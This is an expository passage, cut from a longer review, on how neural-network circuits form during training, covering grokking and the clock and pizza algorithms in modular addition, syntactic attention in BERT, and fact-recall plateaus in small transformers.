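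In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers 50 times each and a model the size of GPT-2 small five times, then compared attention heads across runs. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, so a head in the middle layers often had no close counterpart. A close match does not establish that two heads perform the same function, because heads with similar attention patterns can copy different information.

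The amount of variation also depends on the training setup. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more similar across runs with almost no effect on performance. The residual stream seemed more consistent than the heads that write to it, but Bali and colleagues measured the two differently.

Runs with similar internals may still make different predictions at some stages of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of different runs first converged sharply, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, but only in larger models.

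### What counts as the same circuit

Whether a circuit persists through training depends on how it is defined. If a circuit is a list of attention heads, the agreement circuit changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in every run Yao and colleagues studied. Pythia's name circuit lasted from its formation to the end of training if a circuit is instead defined as a set of roles and the order in which they act. The German example shows that the connections between parts matter too, since both parts existed before one depended on the other.

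Defining a circuit by the roles of its parts is usually more useful for explaining how a model solves a task, and the definition is more likely to apply to another run. But someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular head has to find it again after further training. Under either definition, researchers can't assume that a finished circuit describes the model at the start of training. At step 2,000, for example, Pythia 160M usually favoured "John" where the finished name circuit would predict "Mary".

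## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

Researchers can write down nearly the whole algorithm of a network that only adds numbers, whereas in a language model they usually trace one circuit among many and leave part of the behaviour unexplained. They can also measure how much of the adding network's algorithm is present at each step of training. The standard task is addition modulo a number p, where the count returns to zero when it reaches p, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1.

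Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, generalising long after they have fitted their training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers trained on part of an operation's table and tested on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about 3 only from the equations containing it. In division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, the network fitted the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and was almost perfect only after nearly a million.

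The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training, and needed less than half as much data as most of them. But long training does not guarantee generalisation. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised their training examples, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table.

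### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It took two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and had to output their sum modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and used that whole training set at every step, so each step was one epoch, or full pass through the training data.

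The network represents each number as a point on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the coordinates of a are

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p

Increasing a by p adds k full turns and brings the point back to where it was, so the circle takes care of the modulus. To add a and b, the network must add their angles, but it has only their coordinates. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

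cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network must multiply values from input a by values from input b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by its attention proportions, and both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads compute such products, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the original coordinates. The MLP does the rest of the calculation.

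The output weights then compare the sum with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step needs only fixed weights. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the coordinates at k = 1 are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The first two identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of 1. The next table gives the cosine for each candidate answer at three frequencies, with every α_k equal to 1.

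| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 7 and all three cosines are 1. Every wrong answer gives the same three cosine values in some order, and they add up to −0.5.

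For p = 113, such perfect cancellation would take 56 frequencies, but the trained network relied on five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One would not be enough in practice, because at frequency 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35 that wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly separates it from the correct one.

### Evidence for the algorithm

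Nanda and colleagues first found evidence of the algorithm in the weights. The embedding matrix turns each number into a vector. When they decomposed this matrix into waves of different frequencies, only six frequencies had a significant size. Five of these also appeared in the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits. Ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced those weights with an error below 0.55 per cent of their size.

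The activations also matched. Along each of the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the sum accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in MLP activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. The five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across about 1.4 million output logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

The first neuron the researchers plotted responds periodically to both inputs, at frequency 42. Its activation pattern alone is enough to identify a frequency, but not to show that the network is adding. Researchers can see the addition only when they combine many neurons using the weights that connect them to the logits.

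Ablations showed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the remaining components were slightly harmful. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

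Four more networks with different starting weights learned the same algorithm, each using three or four frequencies. The frequencies differed between networks, so the algorithm was again more consistent than the components that carried it out.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much each one relied on them. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration of such progress measures. The two main ones are opposite ablations of the logits:

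- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves for a + b at the five frequencies remain, along with a constant. It is low once the general algorithm works.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those waves are removed and everything else stays. It is low while the network can still answer from memory.

Memorised answers have no regular pattern across the table, so they are spread over many frequencies, and removing five of those frequencies leaves the answers largely intact. The two measures divide training into three phases.

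| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Flat |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Begins to fall | Keeps falling |

The ordinary loss curves stay nearly flat for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rises, showing that the network's answers on the training pairs increasingly depend on the five frequencies. The weights also shrink during this period, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. All five networks finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times.

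### Why the test curve jumps

Memorisation and the general algorithm give the same answer on a training pair, so one can replace the other without affecting the loss. The memorising components push the output towards wrong answers on unseen pairs, so the network gets those right only when the general algorithm has a stronger effect on the output.

In this made-up example, the general algorithm puts the right answer ahead by G. The memorising components put the right answer ahead by M on training pairs and one wrong answer ahead by M on unseen pairs. In the last column, these two answers are assumed to be the only possible ones.

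| G | M | Lead on training pairs | Lead on unseen pairs | Probability of the right answer on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | above 0.999 |

G and M change by the same amount from each row to the next, but most of the improvement on unseen pairs comes between the third and fourth rows. Restricted loss leaves out M and excluded loss leaves out G, so each can show gradual change that is not visible in the test loss.

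However, the real network did not change at an even pace. During clean-up, its weights shrank faster and concentrated more sharply on the key frequencies. The change was therefore faster than what came before, though the test curve makes it look more abrupt than it was.

The measures also could not have given advance warning, since calculating them required the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial workaround, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest, but this still requires knowing that the algorithm uses waves. They also had no threshold for predicting when the test loss would drop.

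### Why the general circuit wins

If the network already fits its training data, it is not obvious why training would replace one solution with another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights. Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + ½ α × (size of the weights)²

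where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even at perfect accuracy, larger logits reduce the prediction loss a little further by making the correct answers more confident. Weight decay makes that confidence costly. A circuit is more efficient if it needs smaller weights to produce logits of a given size, and training gradually shifts weight towards it.

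The explanation requires that one circuit generalises while the other only memorises, that the general circuit is more efficient, and that it is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked in a simulation that these conditions are enough. They represented the circuits by two fixed tables of answers whose strengths could change, and controlled the learning speeds with the kind of interacting factors that can also make induction heads form abruptly. Grokking occurred when all three conditions were met. The test loss fell without a delay when both circuits were learned equally fast, and never fell when the general circuit was less efficient.

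A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training data grows, because it has to store each new example, while a general circuit already covers them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising 1,000 pairs takes weights of size 20, 2,250 pairs take 30 and 4,000 pairs take 40, while the general circuit takes 30 however many pairs there are. Weight decay then favours memorisation below 2,250 pairs and the general circuit above that. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size.

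The first experiments tested whether memorisation becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, where a less efficient network needs larger weights to produce the same logits. With more data, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights, but networks that used only the general algorithm did not. Efficiency varied considerably between runs, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

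The theory also predicted a reversal, called ungrokking. Networks trained on all the pairs until their accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting is a less likely explanation because the networks saw no new examples in the second stage.

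Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture of them and improve late but only partly. The researchers call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended in this state, one of them with 83 per cent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before improving. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for it but did not require it.

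The main difficulty is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues switched it off in the run that took nearly a million steps. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly. They leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

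*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) puts more emphasis on the size of the initial weights. Controlling that size produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory, and treat large initial weights as one cause of slow learning. If so, the delay depends on the training set-up and is not a necessary stage in learning addition.

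### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is not the only one that solves the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. They trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a different method in networks whose attention was held constant. These networks have no easy way to multiply, because their attention does not depend on the input.

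This second method, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line. It needs only absolute values for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The resulting logits are approximately

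|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first factor makes the network less confident for some pairs than for others with the same answer. With p = 7 and the same three frequencies, the correct logit for 4 + 4 is 3, as in the clock, but for 3 + 5 it is only about 0.62 + 0.22 + 0.90 = 1.75. If two points are opposite, their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't determine their sum. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums.

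Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In the constant-attention network, the logit for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, so different circles compensate for one another's errors. An ordinary network using the clock formula still got every pair right with three circles.

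The researchers then trained separate networks that differed in how far attention could depart from a constant. As attention became more flexible, the algorithm that one-layer networks learned changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more flexibility before this happened. They call this a phase transition, although it does not occur during training.

Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular number representations, and no more than 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complex curves, which the researchers did not explain. Finding circles does not show which algorithm a network uses, since the clock and pizza algorithms both have them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports representations built from a few frequencies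 in a transformer and two MLPs, and calls them universal, but this does not show that all three networks compute the sum in the same way.

### What the variants share

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains some of the variety among networks with one model of a neuron, whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Each wave has a phase, the point in its cycle where it starts. If the two phases match in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two circle vectors and form a disc like the pizza's. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, or ring shape, which keeps the two angles separate.

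He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such neurons work together. They trained a single layer of 512 neurons, with no attention, to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice that of its input weights. If neurons square their inputs, which makes the mathematics easier, each one contributes a useful term proportional to

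cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

plus other terms that depend on its own phase. The phases were spread evenly around the circle, so those other terms cancel when the outputs are added. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among neurons that are each unreliable.

The first factor is the square of the pizza algorithm's. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the useful terms sum to 1.25 at the correct answer, 0.375 at 3 and 6, and −0.5 elsewhere. The two smaller peaks match the paper's general formula, since 3 and 6 are 5 + 5 and 3 + 3 modulo 7. Looking at any single neuron's response would not show the cancellation or these errors.

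Replacing the ReLU in the trained network with a square or an absolute value left accuracy at 100 per cent. Replacing it with a cube, or removing it, reduced accuracy to about 4 per cent, which is chance. Like the pizza algorithm, the solution therefore depends on the part of the ReLU that gives the same output for x and −x.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues prove that, when these weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its output phase starts close to twice its input phase. Its growth speeds up as it gets stronger, so a small early lead is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron.

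Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training a single neuron can leave it with more than one frequency, so training does not always produce the pattern of one frequency per neuron.

He and colleagues also describe grokking somewhat differently from Nanda and colleagues. In their account, the memorising network already contains a distorted version of the wave solution. Weight decay then prunes the losing frequencies while the winning ones continue to grow, and the test loss falls. From about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent. During memorisation, the network first learns pairs that appear in the training data both ways round, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and temporarily gets the others wrong.

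Their analysis describes the weights as waves from the outset, so it does not explain why training finds waves at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the data. For a fixed a, the correct answer is always b moved a places round the circle. Moving a wave round a circle changes its phase but not its frequency, so the data never mix one frequency with another. Ignoring phases, if u, v and z are the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, b and the output, then early in training

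rate of change of u = C × v × z − λu

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and z have the same form. Suppose C is 1 and λ is 0.1. If all three strengths are 0.05, the growth term is 0.0025 and the decay term 0.005, so the wave fades. If they are 0.2, the terms are 0.04 and 0.02, and the wave grows. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold that only some waves pass.

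The researchers tested this with 10 per cent of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training label and got no test pairs right. With weight decay λ at 0.0001, it learned both the rule and the false labels, and at 0.0005 it learned the rule and ignored the false labels. At 0.001 it failed to learn. The derivation assumes small starting weights and covers the early part of training, so it explains the later replacement of memorised answers less well than it explains which structure starts to grow first.

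### Phases already present in failing networks

If frequencies and phases settle early, a network that has only memorised its training data might already contain much of the solution. Swaroop (*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, 2026) tested this in networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, trained to add modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, which switch between two values, rather than smooth sines and cosines.

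Swaroop identified each neuron's main frequency and its phases for the inputs a and b and for the output. He then built a new network using ideal waves with those frequencies and phases, setting every amplitude to 1 and every bias to 0. The averages are over 15 runs.

| Original network | Its test accuracy | Accuracy of the idealised network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, when it had just memorised the training data | 0 per cent | 85.2 per cent |
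| 30 per cent wrong labels, at the end of training | 0.40 per cent | 95.8 per cent |

The same procedure applied to random weights gives accuracy at chance, about 1 per cent, so the frequencies and phases must come from training. But the procedure also adds a good deal of structure itself, by assuming that the solution consists of waves and giving every neuron equal strength. When Swaroop kept the amplitudes and biases of the networks that had just memorised their data, accuracy fell to between 37 and 63 per cent across the levels of label noise.

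Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that the network doesn't use the key frequencies during memorisation. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measure different things. Excluded loss measures whether the network's answers depend on the frequencies, while the idealised network shows whether someone could recover the algorithm from the weights. Similarly, the German neuron in Pythia 70M carried information well before later neurons depended on it. The experiments also used different architectures, and Swaroop's extraction failed on networks with tanh, another common activation function.

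### The effect of the learning rule

Two networks can use the same algorithm with very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule, meaning the way training calculates each neuron's learning signal and turns it into a change in weights. They measured the size of a circuit by an effective count:

effective count = (sum of a_j)² / (sum of a_j²)

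where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective count of 2² / 2 = 2.

A network trained with a standard rule to add modulo 31 used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. Some neurons received weak learning signals, and weight decay shrank their weights. When the researchers made the signals equally strong without changing their directions, the number of neurons used rose to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent, and the network still used the wave algorithm.

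The larger circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted random neurons. The smaller ones could be pruned further and adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using idle neurons.

The effective count also tracks the hidden part of grokking. Under the standard rule, nearly all neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent, the count had fallen to between 59 and 67 per cent of the layer, and it changed little afterwards. The count can be measured without knowing any frequencies, but it would not fall in the same way under a rule that keeps all neurons in use.

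### From small networks to language models

The wave algorithm also appears outside networks trained only on sums of number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a model that takes in and generates images of numbers. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a larger task that includes addition as one step, and found a neuron that closely matched the theoretical wave pattern. Both models were still trained on modular arithmetic.

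A language model that learns arithmetic from ordinary text may do it differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B based on decimal numbers. This circuit can also add months, weekdays and hours, although researchers had expected the model to use its dedicated representations of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit route performs addition modulo 10, but the published graph represents it with features for particular pairs of digits.

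There is less evidence that language models grok during pretraining. Liu and colleagues produced the delay on a language task, but they did so by controlling the starting weights, and none of the experiments described here looked for the delay in ordinary pretraining. Pretraining is also a less favourable setting for grokking, because the delay shrinks or disappears when data is plentiful, and language models train on very large amounts of text.

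Varma and colleagues expect circuit efficiency to matter in language models, but they do not expect a single sharp transition. Their explanation of the jump requires one group of circuits that is learned quickly but is inefficient, another that is learned slowly but is efficient, and nothing in between. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, which probably use circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. They suggest a possible connection to earlier findings that in-context learning faded in small transformers trained without weight decay but remained strong with it. Induction heads apply to any repeated text, so weight decay might preserve them as a more efficient alternative to memorised answers, but Varma and colleagues did not test this.

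## Grammar in BERT and experiments that alter training

Researchers have to interfere with training to test whether an ability depends on a mechanism forming, because watching the mechanism form, as they did with modular addition, doesn't show this. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form, and later researchers clamped activations or, with HAPAX, removed the incentive to copy. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied grammar in a similar way, by suppressing or promoting one internal structure in a language model during chosen periods of its training.

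### How BERT follows grammatical links

BERT is a masked language model that Google released in 2018. Its training procedure hides about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Linguists draw such links as a tree in which every word except one has a single parent. A model that has to guess a hidden "nests" would benefit from attending to "builds" and "ugly". Some of BERT's heads come to specialise in such links, so one head might connect adjectives to nouns and another might connect verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

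The structure score is the share of words whose parent the attention heads predict correctly, measured on 1,000 newspaper articles. Each head's prediction for a word's parent is the other word with the strongest attention to or from that word. For each type of link, the score uses the head with the most accurate predictions.

The researchers scored grammatical ability separately, on the BLiMP benchmark, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". For each sentence, the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model was correct if the acceptable sentence had the higher total, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

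### Structure first, then grammar

In three ordinary training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structure score shot up as the drop began and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and grammatical accuracy started to climb later in the same drop. To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a score f bent upwards most sharply:

bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

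If accuracy at three evenly spaced checkpoints is 55, 56 and 66 per cent, the bend at the middle checkpoint is 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points.

Both changes were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong ones, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps. The learning rate had finished its initial rise at step 10,000, so the training schedule probably did not cause them.

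The order of events fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on the structure. But across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, the models with higher structure scores were no better at grammar, so the structure could have been a by-product of training.

### Penalising attention between linked words

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

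The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, which an automatic parser had identified in advance. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, γ is 0.9. With λ at 0.001, a text with 400 pairs with this value would add 0.36 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by moving attention away from linked words. A negative λ rewards that attention, which promotes the structure, and setting λ to zero returns the model to ordinary training.

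The table gives averages over three runs for each condition. The last two columns show the models' average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on those tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 | Grammar, 300,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
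| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 0.59 | 0.63 |

When the structure was permanently suppressed, neither the jump in structure nor the later jump in grammatical accuracy clearly appeared. By 300,000 steps the suppressed model had nearly caught up on GLUE but was still 13 points behind on grammar, which suggests the structure matters especially for grammar. The standard errors for grammar at that point were as large as 5 points, so the fall from 67 to 62 per cent may be noise.

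Chen and colleagues say the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but the figures support a weaker claim. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the suppressed model had about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing at 100,000 steps, and about half at 300,000. Chen and colleagues also accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

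Promoting the structure lowered the loss early on but did lasting damage to the model's overall quality. At 100,000 steps, the promoted model's loss was 0.62 nats higher than the ordinary model's, which means it gave the hidden word only about 54 per cent as much probability. Its grammar was no better. More syntactic attention than the model would develop by itself therefore seems to make it worse at something else.

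### A competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before the ordinary model's main drop, and for a while the suppressed model was the best of the three. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned another strategy, which syntactic attention normally holds back, and they think it relies on the general content of a passage. The suppressed model first improved at predicting hidden words in long stretches of text, and only later in short ones. It concentrated its attention on a few words, but these were less often the nearest ones.

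The shift to distant words may be a direct effect of the penalty. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. This would not explain why the model did better for a time.

If the two strategies compete, briefly delaying syntactic attention might let the model benefit from both. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner than in the ordinary model and its score jumped further. The loss was 0.02 nats lower at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. The researchers chose to lift the penalty at 3,000 steps because doing so gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which slightly biases the comparison in favor of the delay.

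Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and long enough suppression prevented it. The worst time to remove the penalty was around 6,000 steps, while the models were learning the other strategy. Models whose penalty was removed then did worse on all the measures than those whose penalty was removed earlier or later, even when every model had the same 50,000 steps to recover.

### What ablation could not have settled

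Earlier researchers had removed specialised heads from finished models and found that this did more damage than removing other heads. But a finished model can depend on a component even if a model trained without it would have worked just as well. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit, and a later one has learned to subtract 2. Their effects cancel, so ablating only the first lowers the logit by 2. If the model had been trained without the first component, the second would have had nothing to cancel.

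Suppression during training avoids this problem because the rest of the model can adapt. The suppressed BERT had 300,000 steps to learn grammar some other way and only partly succeeded. This is evidence about what the model needs in order to learn, but it does not show how much a normally trained BERT still uses those heads once training is finished, which ablation can measure.

The penalty may also have changed more than its target. It applies to strong attention between linked words in any head, whatever that attention is used for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. They point out that grammatical ability still rose after syntactic attention did, even when they shifted the timing of syntactic attention, but a closely associated pattern would probably have shifted too. Penalising attention between unrelated neighbouring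 words would help separate the effects of grammar and distance.

### Recall circuits that form while the loss is flat

In BERT the structure formed as the loss fell steeply, but *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that formed while the loss barely moved. The researchers trained a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters on invented biographies of 64,000 people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. The researchers kept five of these patterns back for testing, a different five for each person, so the model had to recall facts in wordings it had not seen for that person.

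They measured the loss only on the words that state an attribute. A model that has learned which universities exist, but not who attended which, can do no better than spread its probability over all of them. With 200 equally likely universities, that gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The model soon reached the corresponding loss across the attributes and stayed there, getting almost no facts right, before it began to learn about individuals.

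According to earlier studies of fully trained models, recall has three steps. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, the MLPs look up stored facts about that person, and attention in a late layer carries the relevant fact to the position where the model uses it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until this late attention develops. When the model predicts the wrong employer, the correction reaches the name through the same attention that carries the fact forward. If that attention rises from 2 to 60 per cent, the correction along this route becomes 30 times as large, other things being equal.

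To test this, they saved a model at various points in training, then trained a new one from the same starting weights. The new model used the saved model's attention patterns throughout training and learned everything else. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model's training had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, probably because at those steps the saved model was attending to phrases such as "works for", which indicate the kind of attribute, rather than to the name.

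This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but the experiment replaced all the attention patterns at once, so it could not pick out one circuit. The researchers narrowed it down by observing that attention from the attribute to the name rose during the plateau, while the first layer was already gathering names within a few hundred steps. They note that this part of the evidence is correlational and does not cover what the heads copy.

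The plateau's length was also nearly proportional to the number of people. Another possible explanation, then, is that a model must be trained on the same person several times before it learns that the facts about them stay the same. With 128 biographies per step, each of the 64,000 people came up about once every 500 steps. The two explanations are compatible, since this repetition may teach the model to attend to names. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, unless the imbalance was extreme.

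Barez and colleagues cite both studies as signs that monitoring a model's internals could give early warning of new abilities, although this evidence is retrospective too.

### Does an explanation need the training history?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI must study training. They think most interpretability research explains why a finished model gave a certain output, but that it should also explain why the model developed that behaviour. A circuit found in one set of weights may be an accident of that training run, while an account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

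One of their examples is the class-selective neuron, which responds mainly to one kind of image. Such neurons once looked like a promising way to interpret image networks, but networks often worked as well or better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* traced their history in a network trained for 90 passes through its data. The study measured selectivity as

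selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is a neuron's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on the others. Averages of 0.8 and 0.2 give a selectivity of 0.6.

In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and fell over the next few. When the researchers added a penalty on selectivity to the loss from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training, but adding it after the first or fifth pass made little difference. The selective neurons in the finished network's early and middle layers therefore seem to remain from an earlier stage when they were useful. In the last layers, selective neurons stayed important until the end of training.

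Biderman and colleagues call selectivity a side effect of training, which understates its role in the first pass. The example also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Ablation had already shown that the finished network could do without many of these neurons, and the training history explained why they were there.

Neel Nanda took the opposing view in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said mechanistic interpretability was, to a first approximation, "entirely about looking at the final network", and that its core task was to understand one checkpoint, however long that took. In his work on modular addition, he said, he had tried hard to understand the finished network, and the account of its training then "just fell out". He expected that some components, like vestigial organs, could be explained only by their history, but he did not know of an example. The study of class-selective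 neurons appeared about three months later.

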